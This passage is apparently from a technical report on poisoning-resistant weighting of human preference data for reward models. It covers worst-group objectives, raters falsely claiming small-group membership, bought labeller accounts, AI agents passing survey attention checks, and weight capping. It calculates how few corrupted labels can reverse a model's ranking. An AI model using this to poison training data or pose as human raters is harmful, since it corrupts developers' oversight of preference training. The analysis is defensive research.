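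The effect of deliberate corruption is easiest to see with one pair of responses and a model that must use the same score gap for everyone. The table compares the model's predicted share for A under post-stratification with the share that minimises the highest group loss. It also includes a variant in which 90% of the raters outside D prefer A.

| Members of D taken over | Weighted, 51.1% of others prefer A | Worst-group, 51.1% of others prefer A | Weighted, 90% of others prefer A | Worst-group, 90% of others prefer A |
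|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 51.1% | 87% | 60% |
| 1 | 51% | 50% | 86% | 50% |
| 6 | 46% | 50% | 81% | 50% |

Taking over one member of D splits the group evenly, which removes the model's preference for A entirely, even when 90% of the other raters prefer A. Any score gap in favour of A then raises D's loss above 0.69, and any gap in favour of B raises the majority's loss above 0.69, so the highest loss is smallest when the gap is zero. Taking over more members of D changes nothing, so the attacker can cancel the majority's preference but not reverse it.

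The safer objective therefore depends on how close the decision is. In the original example, three corrupted members of D can make a weighted model rank B above A, but they can't do this under the worst-group objective. When the majority has a clear preference, however, only the weighted model preserves it. If A is safe and B is dangerous, a model that scores them equally is already a serious failure.

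Ramesh and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by adding the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer groups differently. Corrupted labels from D should then mainly affect the answers that D receives. This protection doesn't work if the finished chatbot does not know which group a user belongs to.

The MaxMin method could give one group even more control. If D's reward model gave the lowest average score whatever the language model did, every training step would follow D's preferences alone. It is unclear how easily an attacker could cause this by falsifying labels, because choices between responses show only differences in scores. The overall level of a group's scores depends partly on details of training unless the developer puts the reward models on a common scale. For the same reason, the developer may struggle to tell which group is worst off.

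An attacker also may not need to join an existing demographic group. When group membership is unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues assign each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's labels, retrain the reward models, and repeat. This sorted all their simulated raters correctly. But dishonest raters who coordinated their answers might form their own group, and training would then optimize for that group whenever its score was lowest.

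These risks are inferred from the objectives, since neither team added corrupted labels in its main experiments. Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from five countries, with 309 to 712 questions per country, and improved the result for the worst-off countries. None of those groups was as scarce as D. Scarcity causes problems even without an attacker. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the MaxMin method served a simulated minority much worse when that minority supplied only a few percent of the labels.

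### Outliers in worst-case training

Experiments with classifiers support the concern that bad labels can get extra weight. In *DORO* (2021), Zhai, Dan and colleagues studied methods for developers who do not know each example's group. One such method minimises the average loss on the hardest examples, say the top 10%, in the hope that these include the people the model serves badly. But mislabelled examples are also hard to predict, so they are especially common in that 10%.

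On COMPAS, worst-case training was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 with the highest loss under ordinary training. After that, worst-case training was stable and accurate. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but worst-case training got much worse and became unstable again.

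The remedy proposed by Zhai and colleagues, DORO, discards a small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each step and then focuses on the hardest of the rest. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-off group was 54% with ordinary training, 66% with worst-case training, and 72% with DORO. On a dataset of online comments, worst-case training did no better than ordinary training (64% compared with 65%), while DORO reached 68%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best settings using validation data with known group membership, and the method is meant to work without that information.

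A high loss can mean that a label is dishonest, but an honest label from a group like D also has a high loss if it contradicts what the model has learned from the majority. On the photographs, DORO worked best when it discarded 0.5% of the examples, and accuracy for the worst-off group fell when it discarded too much. The smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the examples. In the running example, D supplies 1% of the labels, so a filter that removes the 1% with the highest loss could in principle remove all of D's labels.

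DORO's theoretical guarantee is also weakest for small groups. It limits the worst group's loss, but the limit can be no lower than an error term inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data. If 0.5% of the data is corrupted, that term is about twice the typical size of the loss when the smallest group makes up 10% of the data, and about 21 times when it makes up 1%, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

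Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that objectives focused on the hardest examples can amplify outliers, even when a method tries to account for those outliers. They propose training against small changes to the examples instead. For a class of models that includes logistic regression, they prove that corrupting a share ε of the data causes an error of at most O(√ε). The guarantee covers both dishonest training data and a moderate difference between the training data and later use. But a model protected against small changes to the examples may still fail a small group, because that group may need the model to learn something quite different from the majority's view.

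A developer who wants to help the worst-off group without giving it unlimited influence can combine that group's loss with the ordinary average loss. Ramesh and colleagues suggest such a compromise because focusing only on the worst-off group may reduce average performance. Combining the two also restores a limit on a small group's weight. If the worst-off group's loss counts for 10% of the objective and the unweighted average for 90%, D can never have more than 10.9% of the total weight, which is close to its limit under post-stratification.

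## False claims to belong to an upweighted group

Limiting D's total weight does not stop raters outside D from claiming a share of it. Demographic data is usually self-reported, so raters are counted in D if they say they belong to it. In the running example, a majority rater can move A's share by 0.091 percentage points. If that rater falsely claims to belong to D, they become its eleventh member and can move A's share by 0.91 points, ten times as much.

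Few raters would lie about their group just to get a larger weight, since the weight doesn't affect their pay. They have more reason to lie when a job is open only to members of D. Researchers recruit hardest from the groups they have too few of, so claiming to belong to a group with a large weight often pays best. Other raters end up in D because they answer without reading the questions, and a few may want to change the result. These causes call for different remedies, but the weighting affects the labels in the same way in each case.

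### How a few false claims fill a small stratum

Suppose 1% of the 990 raters outside D say that they belong to it. That is about ten people, so D now has 20 recorded members, and half of them are false. If p is the group's true share of the raters, f is the share of everyone else who falsely claims membership, and all true members identify themselves, then:

false share of the recorded group = f × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − p) + p)

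| True share of the raters | False share if 1% of others claim membership | False share if 5% of others claim membership |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 1% (stratum D) | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% |

An error rate that hardly affects the data on gender can therefore ruin the data on a small minority, even if 99% of raters report their demographics truthfully.

The developer sees 20 members of D and calculates the weights accordingly. The weight of each falls from 10 to 5, the design effect falls from 1.82 to 1.33, and the effective sample size rises from 550 to about 754. By the usual diagnostic, the data has improved. The effect on the result depends on how the ten false members answer, assuming that 51.1% of the remaining 980 raters still prefer A:

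| The ten false members | D's recorded support for A | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|
| None present | 60% | 52.0% |
| Answer like the majority | 55.6% | 51.6% |
| Answer at random | 55% | 51.5% |
| All choose A | 80% | 54.0% |
| All choose B | 30% | 49.0% |

The effective sample size is 754 in each of the last four rows, because Kish's formula uses only the weights.

If the false members answer like the majority, they undo about half of the correction the weights were meant to provide. In a pool of 1,000, the typical error falls from 2.1 points to 1.9 because the lower weights reduce noise by more than the false claims add in bias. The developer could have achieved the same reduction without false claims by using lower weights. In a pool of 100,000 with the same proportions, the typical error rises from 0.2 points to 0.5 because bias matters more than noise at that size.

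A developer who knows the rate of false claims can correct for them, but the corrected estimate is noisy. Suppose the developer knows that half of D is false, but not which half. D's 55.6% would then lie midway between the majority's 51.1% and the true members' figure, which must be 60%. This correction doubles the difference between D and the majority, and so doubles the error in that difference. The estimate for D would have a standard error of about 22 points, compared with 15 if the developer could identify the ten true members and use only their answers. The correction also fails if the false members don't answer like the majority.

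### Claims made to qualify for paid work

*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) describes a base-rate problem in which most prescreening responses are honest but most study participants are impostors. In four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, a substantial number of participants misstated their demographics or possessions to qualify. Some had been told the eligibility criteria, and others worked them out after an earlier rejection or from experience with similar studies.

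Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, found that impostors made up a larger share of a study's participants when the group it was meant for was rarer. They first asked about 1,000 MTurk workers about themselves when nothing depended on the answers. Later they offered the same people studies that were open only to certain groups, and compared the new answers with the old. In a study for women, who were 49% of the panel, 25% of participants had earlier said they were men. In a study for people aged 50 or over, who were 13% of the panel, 43% of participants were impostors. In a study for kayak owners, who were 7% of the panel, 83% were impostors. The impostors lied even though a consent form had warned them that researchers might link their answers across studies.

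When the same question did not decide who could take part, at most 4% of answers changed, and no answers about age or gender changed. So most of the mismatch came from the incentive to qualify rather than forgetfulness.

One of these studies used a task similar to what raters do. Participants repeatedly chose between phone cases, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to a case's appeal, much as a reward model infers scores from choices. Women slightly preferred black cases to pink ones, and honest men strongly preferred black. The men posing as women, of whom there were only 35, preferred pink, apparently because they were guessing what a woman would choose. Impostors may therefore replace a group's preferences with a stereotype, rather than just dilute them. In the running example, if the false members all chose A because they thought D would like it, A's share would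 rise to 54%.

People who falsely claimed a Catholic upbringing agreed less with a statement by the Pope than real Catholics did, perhaps because the impostors gave their own opinions. Wessling and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias impostors introduce is very hard to predict.

People also lie about their eligibility outside MTurk, whose workers might be unusually willing to do so. *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,275 adults from a panel that a survey company had recruited by random sampling of the US population. Participants were randomly assigned to different entry rules for a one-minute survey. When flu vaccination did not affect eligibility, 52% said they had recently had the vaccine. That share was 62% to 63% when only vaccinated people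 could take part, and 42% to 47% when only unvaccinated people could. From these differences, the paper estimates that 10.5% to 22.8% of ineligible people lied. Offering $20 instead of $5 did not produce more lying, so lower pay would probably not have prevented it.

Lying about a vaccine is easier than lying about one's ethnicity, and Wessling and colleagues found less deception about age and gender than about pets and kayaks. Still, even at the lowest rate in that range, false members of D would far outnumber real ones. If 10.5% of the other 990 raters claimed membership, D would have 114 recorded members, 104 of them false. Each would have a weight of 0.88, the effective sample size would be 998, and A's share would be 51.2%, the same as without weights. The developer would think the pool contained slightly too many members of D and hardly needed weighting.

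False claims also make it harder to reduce the noise from weighting by recruiting more people from D. Suppose the developer advertises ten places for members of D on a platform where they make up 1% of users. If the same 10.5% of ineligible people apply, nine of the ten new raters will probably not belong to D.

Wessling and colleagues recommend that researchers first ask everyone about their background in a survey that pays regardless of the answers, and later show the restricted job only to those who qualify. Developers could similarly record raters' demographics before deciding which groups they need. This removes most of the motive to lie, but perhaps not all of it on a platform where experienced workers already know which profiles attract invitations.

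### Careless answers that look like membership

People can put themselves in the wrong group by accident. In February 2022 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked participants in an online survey that anyone could join whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which virtually no American has. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) reports that 12% of respondents under 30 said they did. Among those who described themselves as Hispanic, 24% said so, compared with 2% of everyone else.

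Pew uses the term "bogus respondents" for people who make no effort to answer survey questions truthfully. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes-or-no question, so a person who says yes to everything will be recorded as Hispanic, just as they will claim to be a submarine officer if asked. Respondents may say yes out of habit, or deliberately, because it helps them qualify for surveys. Pew considers both explanations plausible and has not established how much each contributes.

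The resulting errors can be large. In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center repeated the question a month later in a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses and got 3%. If 3% is right and bogus respondents agree with everything, they would need to make up only about 18% of the supposed young adults to raise the result to 20%.

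*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), Pew's most detailed test, surveyed 11,114 people just after the 2024 US presidential election. The questionnaire included four trap questions: whether people used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist; whether they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920; whether they had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes); and whether they had served on a rare class of icebreaker. Of the respondents, 18% failed at least one. The failure rate was 22 percentage points higher among self-described Hispanics than among white respondents, and it was also unusually high among people who said they were under 30.

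Bad answers attributed to young or Hispanic people more likely come from insincere respondents who claim to belong to these groups, so Mercer warns against concluding that the real members are poor survey-takers. If the developer blames the group and reduces its weight, the real members lose influence because of answers that other people gave.

The design of a form can add to the problem. Bogus respondents tend to choose options near the top of a list, and the menu for year of birth in this survey began with 2006, so anyone who picked from the top was recorded as about 18 years old. Yes-or-no questions carry a similar risk. Before any screening, 7% of adults in Mercer's survey said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. If the same share of the 990 majority raters also said yes to belonging to D, they would add 69 false members to ten true ones. Asking raters to choose their group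 from a randomly ordered list should avoid many of these errors with almost no extra effort.

Careless answers can also skew in one direction. Respondents who said yes to ten or more questions claimed to have voted for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, people who habitually said yes favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suspects that many of these respondents name whoever won.

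Raters who habitually choose the first option are a more obvious danger for preference labels. If the ten false members of D always chose the first response and B always came first, A's share would fall to 49%. Randomising the order for each rater would make these ten equally likely to choose A or B, and A's expected share would be 51.5%.

### Three screens compared

Mercer tried three ways of removing bogus respondents from the same sample. The first used the four traps. The second used Sentry, a commercial prescreening system that asks a few test questions, checks written answers and examines technical data about the respondent's device. The third asked people for their name and address and kept only those who matched a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters in the United States. Mercer reweighted the remaining respondents each time, then compared three signs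 of poor data. One of these, the order effect, is how much more often people chose an answer when it came early in the list.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions, Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% or less | 3% | 18% |
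| Unsuitable written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average order effect, all adults | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Average order effect, Hispanic adults | 12 points | 5 points | 6 points | 16 points |

The traps worked about as well as the prescreening and removed far fewer people. The yes-saying figures make the traps look slightly better than they are, because the traps themselves catch people who say yes to everything. The order effect is not biased in this way, and it fell just as clearly.

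Matching respondents against the voter file made the data worse because it excluded the half who declined to give their name and address. These were mostly careful people who valued their privacy, and only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to identify themselves. The figure was still 12% among those who matched, so some bogus respondents evidently gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone other than themselves.

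These percentages imply that roughly 60% of the yes-sayers passed the check, but only about 34% of everyone else did. If false members of D passed at the yes-sayers' rate and true members at the other rate, the check would leave about three true members and six false ones, raising the false share from half to nearly two thirds. A check lowers the false share only if false members fail it more often than true members do, and the developer can't assume this just because the check requires more information.

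A developer who judges a screen only by its effect on the final result may also reject one that works. Before screening, Mercer's survey had Harris and Trump tied at 48%, though Trump had won by about two points. Every screen moved the estimate further from the truth, to a Harris lead of between three and seven points, because the honest respondents leaned too far towards Harris and the bogus ones had been offsetting that error.

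### Bought accounts

A rater who takes over someone else's account can also take on the demographic group recorded for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) describes an investigation by the psychologist Leib Litman and his team into MTurk respondents with a history of giving poor data, whom many researchers had taken for bots. The team showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant, which is called brinjal in India. The respondents gave the Indian name 96% of the time. Video interviews confirmed that they were people, often with limited English, who wanted to earn money from surveys meant for Americans. The team also found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale.

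The workers who label data for AI companies have a similar market. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people buying and selling accounts for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, and for other companies including CrowdGen and Prolific. Workers in poorer countries can use these accounts to get jobs at Western rates. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes secret WhatsApp groups where labellers learn to disguise their location, keep several accounts in case they lose one, and have AI models do the work.

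There seems to be no public estimate of how many preference labels come from such accounts. Bought accounts are a worry for weighting because they keep the original owner's profile. If the seller was a genuine member of D, the buyer inherits a weight of 10 and perhaps a completed identity check. The buyer usually just wants to work, but a developer who weights by location is paying for labels from people who live there, not from people who live elsewhere and hide it.

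### AI-generated raters and deliberate attacks

A user can have an AI model answer surveys under any demographic profile. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys as a person of a given age, race, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It also never reported an impossible experience, such as a visit to the moon, so the kind of trap question that worked best in Mercer's comparison would not have detected it.

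Westwood then calculated how many fake respondents would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. The number was between 10 and 52. Demographic weights could lower it if the fake respondents claimed to belong to groups that are scarce in the sample. In the running example, six newcomers to D would be enough to reverse the result, compared with 46 to the majority.

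Agents that can complete a survey may still be unable to get into a real panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood's agent took isolated surveys and never had to build a credible account history or pass a platform's checks on devices and behaviour over time. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their objection is still sound, because an attacker needs a credible account as well as a working agent, although a bought account might supply the missing history.

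Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. Their best tests included checks of typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that software reads but people don't see. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on a service that recruits through MTurk. These figures are rough because each platform had at most 205 respondents, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant.

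Estimates of AI use in online surveys vary with the platform and with what counts as AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying doesn't prove AI use, but it does show that an identity check is weak evidence of who wrote an answer.

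Most people who run these agents probably want the fee. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, describe them as survey participants trying to earn a few dollars by having an agent do the work. Cost deters them somewhat. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that evaded detection, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. Cost would hardly deter someone who wants a particular result, because six completed surveys would cost less than $40. Running an agent may also have become cheaper since then.

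Small specialist studies are especially vulnerable to fake responses if anyone with the link can take part. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (2026) describes a survey about foot care that was expected to get about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the research team suspected that AI had written most of the responses. A jump that large is obvious, but ten extra people claiming to belong to D over several months would look like successful recruitment.

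### Checking who belongs

A developer could ask raters who claim to belong to D to prove it. An identity document shows a person's age and usually their nationality, but most don't record religion or ethnicity, and many people have no other document that would prove either. Religion and ethnicity, along with location, are also the traits for which the audit of nine reward models described earlier found the largest gaps between groups.

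Stricter checks can also require raters to prove details such as ethnicity and religion, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Workers have begun to challenge the checks that platforms already make. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, reports that the complaints accuse Scale AI of unlawfully tracking workers on its Outlier platform and subjecting them to invasive biometric verification. Regulators have yet to rule on these allegations, but they show that a stricter check can create legal problems even if it reduces false claims of group membership.

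Honest members may also refuse or fail eligibility checks. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* (2026), a study of young adults in Jamaica and the United Kingdom, describes seven people in two online focus groups whom the researchers suspected of lying about their eligibility. The signs included vague answers, unfamiliarity with British supermarkets and email timestamps from other time zones. The researchers decided not to exclude anyone solely for being unwilling or unable to use a camera. Genuine participants can have a poor connection, a shared room or another good reason to stay off screen.

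In a group as small as D, every refusal to be checked does noticeable harm. Suppose the developer checks the 20 recorded members. Half of the ten true members refuse, and eight of the ten false ones fail. Seven people remain, two of them false. The false share of D has fallen from 50% to 29%, but each remaining member now has a weight of about 14, and the effective sample size has dropped from 754 to 443. Each of the two impostors can move the result by 1.4 points, almost three times as much as before. If they passed because they were the most determined to get in, the check has given more influence to the people it most needed to exclude. And if the five true members who refused differ from the five who agreed, for example because they have more to fear from being identified, D's estimate is biased even without impostors.

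The developer can reasonably start with measures that don't burden honest members, such as asking about demographics before any job depends on the answers, avoiding yes-or-no questions about membership, and not disclosing which strata carry large weights. Asking again some months later catches people who change their answers to suit a job, since honest answers about age and gender hardly change. It doesn't catch people who lie consistently or who bought their accounts.

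For those cases, the developer may need an identity check, ideally by a third party that confirms membership without passing on the documents. Raters should also have to confirm their identity again from time to time, because a check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account a year later. The developer should test the check on a small sample and count how many true members it turns away. Mercer's voter-file result shows why this test is needed. If D's recorded membership suddenly doubles, the developer should investigate before relying on the larger effective sample size.

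## Capping the weights

Screening will miss some dishonest raters, so a developer may also want to limit how much influence any one member of D has. The simplest way is a weight cap, which sets a maximum weight for each rater. Survey statisticians call this trimming and use it mainly to reduce noise. A cap also makes attacks harder, but it takes weight away from the group that the weighting was meant to serve.

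### The procedure

The developer picks a limit, cuts every larger weight down to it, and spreads the excess over the other raters so that the total stays the same. In a review of such methods, Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, give the most common version:

new weight = the cap, for raters at or above the cap

new weight = γ × old weight, for everyone else

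The factor γ is chosen to restore the original total weight. With a cap of 3 in the running example, the ten members of D keep 30 of their 100 units of weight. The other 990 raters go from 900 units to 970, so γ is 970 / 900 = 1.078 and each of their weights rises from 0.909 to 0.980. Standard statistical software also redistributes the excess among the untrimmed cases, according to R Documentation's *Trim sampling weights*. Because γ is above 1, it can raise a weight that was just under the cap above the limit, in which case the developer repeats the step.

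After trimming, the weighted pool no longer matches the population. A developer who uses raking can rake again, which raises some of the trimmed weights, then trim again, and repeat both steps. This process can converge when the targets cover several traits separately, because other old raters and other rural raters can make up for a shortage of old rural ones. It can't work for D, because D's ten raters, with weights of at most 3, hold at most 3% of the total weight, while D is 10% of the population. The developer has to give up either the cap or the match, unless D grows to 34 raters.

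### A cap of 3 in the running example

| | Full weights | Cap of 3 | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's share of the weight | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| A's share | 52.0% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Effective sample size (Kish) | 550 | 961 | 1,000 |
| Influence of one member of D | 1 point | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Fewest replacements needed | 3 | 5 | 13 |
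| Fewest insertions needed | 6 | 10 | 25 |

The cap removes nearly all of the extra noise but has a more modest effect on attacks. Although each member of D has less than a third of their former influence, an attacker needs only five of them instead of three, because A's lead over 50% has shrunk from 2 points to 1.4. If the lead had stayed at 2 points, the attacker would have needed all six of A's supporters in D and three other raters. The cap also makes attacks from outside D easier, reducing the number of replacements needed from 23 to 15.

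Whether the cap makes the result more accurate depends on how much D differs from everyone else. It moves 7% of the weight from D to the other raters. If support for A in D differs from support elsewhere by a gap g, the capped result is off by 0.07 × g on average. In return, the variance falls from 0.000444 to 0.000259. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so the cap lowers it only if:

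(0.07 × g)² < 0.000444 − 0.000259

This gives a break-even gap of about 0.19, or 19 points. The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for several gaps, with the same variance of answers as in the example.

| Gap between D and the rest | Full weights | Cap of 3 | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 points (the example) | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
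| 20 points | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 40 points | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The cap does slightly better than both alternatives at the example's gap of 9 points, but at 40 points it raises the error by half. It is therefore most harmful when D's view is most distinct, which is the case that motivated weighting. In the reply on Andrew Gelman's blog, the director of the USC/*Los Angeles Times* poll gave a similar reason for leaving its weights untrimmed.

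The break-even gap also shrinks as the pool grows and the noise falls. With 100,000 raters in the same proportions, it is only 1.9 points. For a gap of 9 points, a cap of 3 no longer helps once the pool reaches about 4,800 raters.

A developer who looks only at average accuracy can easily miss the damage. Suppose D agrees with everyone else on 90 of 100 prompts and differs by 40 points on the other ten. The cap reduces the typical error across all 100 prompts from 2.1 points to 1.8, but raises it from 2.1 to 3.2 on the ten where D disagrees.

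Survey evidence fits this arithmetic. Chen and colleagues simulated samples of 200 under 23 scenarios and included an estimator with weights capped at three times the mean. The capped estimator did well when the answers were unrelated to the weights, but its bias grew when they were related. They also used one real sample of 200 Texas schools to estimate the average number of pupils per school who receive free lunches. The true figure was 325. Weights matched to the mix of urban and rural schools gave 365, and capping those weights gave 372. The large weights belonged to small schools with few such pupils, so capping them moved the estimate further from the true figure.

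NAEP's *Trimming of School Base Weights*, which documents the procedure for a US programme of school tests, assumes that the fall in variance more than makes up for the added bias. That assumption is reasonable when a large weight is an accident of sampling, but much less safe when everyone with a large weight belongs to the same group. Even in ordinary surveys, Beaumont (2009) argues, the gains from trimming are usually modest, because it changes only a few weights and a large weight is not necessarily a problem.

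### How surveys choose the limit

Many surveys cap weights at three times the mean weight, although nothing in the theory singles out that multiple. Elliott (2008), in *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming*, uses this rule of thumb as his example of a limit fixed in advance.

Weights can also be capped at a percentile. For the Pew survey that compared ways of screening out bogus respondents, Mercer trimmed the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. This works smoothly when a survey has many different weights, as that one did because it matched eight sets of population figures. But a percentile limits how many raters can have a large weight, not how large that weight can be, so its effect on a single small stratum can depend on a few raters. If D had 11 of the 1,000 raters, the 99th percentile would fall inside D and nobody would lose any weight. If D had nine, the 99th percentile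 would be the majority's weight, and the rule would cut D's members to that weight. Two more members could therefore raise D's share of the weight from about 1% to 10%.

Rules based on the median can go wrong in a similar way. One such rule caps weights at the median plus six times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the weights). In the running example, 99% of the raters share one weight, so the interquartile range is zero and the rule would remove D's extra weight entirely.

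The NAEP programme's own rule, which Chen and colleagues describe, uses all the weights:

cap = √(c × average squared weight)

After choosing c, the developer trims the weights above the cap, recalculates the average squared weight and the cap, and repeats until no weight is above the cap. With c = 10, the first cap in the running example is 4.3. Trimming lowers the average squared weight, which lowers the next cap, until the cap settles at 3.2. Another rule, proposed by the statistician Frank Potter, fits a probability distribution to the weights and trims those in its top 1%, typically repeating this about ten times.

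None of these rules uses the raters' answers, so none can show whether D's view is distinct. Data-driven rules are designed to estimate this. Elliott describes one that Cox and McGrath published in 1981. The developer calculates the result under a range of caps. For each cap, the developer adds the estimated variance to the squared difference between the capped and fully weighted results, then chooses the cap with the lowest sum. In the running example that cap is 3.2, close to the conventional 3.

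This rule treats the whole observed gap between D and the others as real. But the gap of 9 points has a standard error of about 16, so it could easily be chance. Potter's version, from 1988, corrects for this:

estimated mean squared error = (capped result − full result)² − variance of the full result + 2 × covariance of the two results

In the running example, Potter's formula gives a cap of 1, which means no weighting, because the data contain no convincing evidence that D differs from the other raters.

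The correction is sound on average, but with ten raters the resulting cap is very unstable. If seven members of D had preferred A instead of six, the same formula would have given a cap of about 4.8. One person's answer would then have moved A's share from 51.2% to 52.0%, partly by changing D's support for A and partly by changing the cap. That 0.8-point shift is nearly as large as the 1-point shift one member can cause without a cap, and well above the 0.3 points under a fixed cap of 3. A developer worried about attackers should therefore not let the answers determine the cap.

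Data-driven rules also have a practical drawback. They give a different cap for every question, which in preference data means every prompt, and a cap can't be estimated from a prompt with only one label. The benefits seem to have been small too. *Bayesian weight trimming for generalized linear regression models* describes earlier data-driven approaches as only a little more efficient than full weighting.

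In 2000, Elliott and Roderick Little proposed a less abrupt method. Their model averages the results from all possible cutoffs instead of choosing one, and gives more influence to cutoffs that fit the data better. In the running example, which has only two strata, the result is a blend of the unweighted 51.2% and the fully weighted 52.0%. The first version sometimes pooled strata that really differed, so Elliott later let the model combine any neighbouring strata rather than only those with the largest weights. Chen and colleagues report that this approach is robust, with substantial gains when the answers are only weakly related to the weights. It is close to partial pooling, which works as a soft cap.

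### Merging strata

Merging a small stratum with a neighbour also limits its members' weights. Elliott shows that if the cap equals the average weight of the strata above the cutoff, capping gives the same result as merging those strata and assuming that their members share one average opinion.

Merging and capping differ in who receives the weight that D loses. Suppose the developer merges D with a stratum of 33 raters who make up 3% of the population. The merged stratum has 43 raters and 13% of the population, so each member has a weight of 3.02. D's ten members then hold 3% of the total weight, just as they do under a cap of 3. But the 7% they lose goes entirely to the other 33 raters in the merged stratum, whose share rises from 3% to 10%, while a cap would have spread it over everyone.

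The bias is then 0.07 times the gap between D and its neighbours, rather than between D and the whole majority. If D is a small religious minority and its neighbours belong to a related faith, merging may preserve much of what weighting was meant to add. If the developer picks the neighbours for convenience, merging could be worse than a cap. Merging also gives an attacker more targets, because 43 raters instead of ten now have an influence of 0.3 points each.

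### A cap chosen for security

The break-even calculation has nothing to do with attackers. A developer who wants protection from them should start from the number of corrupted raters to withstand. If the weights average 1 and n raters judge a pair, a rater with the maximum weight c holds c / n of the total. Taking over k such raters can move the result by at most k × c / n. To keep this within a tolerated shift t, the developer needs:

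c ≤ t × n / k

In the running example, a weight cap of 0.01 × 1,000 / 5 = 2 keeps five corrupted raters from moving the result by more than 1 point.

The developer could instead require only that the attackers fail to reverse the decision, in which case t is A's lead. In the running example, that lead is 1.11 + 0.089 × c points, where c is the cap, and each member of D who switches to B reduces the lead by 0.1 × c points. The result withstands three replacements if the cap is below about 5.3, four if it is below 3.6, five below 2.7 and six below 2.2. However, corrupted raters may already be in the pool, so the developer doesn't know what the lead would be without them. It is safer to fix t in advance and treat any lead smaller than t as undecided.

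In large pools, noise and poisoning can call for very different caps. With 100,000 raters and five attackers, the formula allows weights of up to 200, so D's weight of 10 needs no cap. But if the developer expects a fixed share of the pool to be corrupted, say 0.5%, the cap stays at 2 however large the pool is. Noise gives almost no reason for a cap in a pool this large. A cap of 3 would raise the number of replacements needed in D from 201 to 460, but it would also triple the typical error, from 0.2 points to 0.6, and most of the lost accuracy would fall on D.

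A related rule comes from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model and send in updates instead of their data. Each client usually gets a weight proportional to how much data it reports having. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, point out that a dishonest client can exaggerate this amount, much as a rater can falsely claim to belong to D. Let α be the share of clients that may be dishonest, and α* the share of the total weight that dishonest clients can hold without defeating the aggregation method. Their rule uses the highest cap on weights at which the heaviest α of the clients hold no more than α* of the total. They show that no other adjustment that meets this limit stays closer to the original weights.

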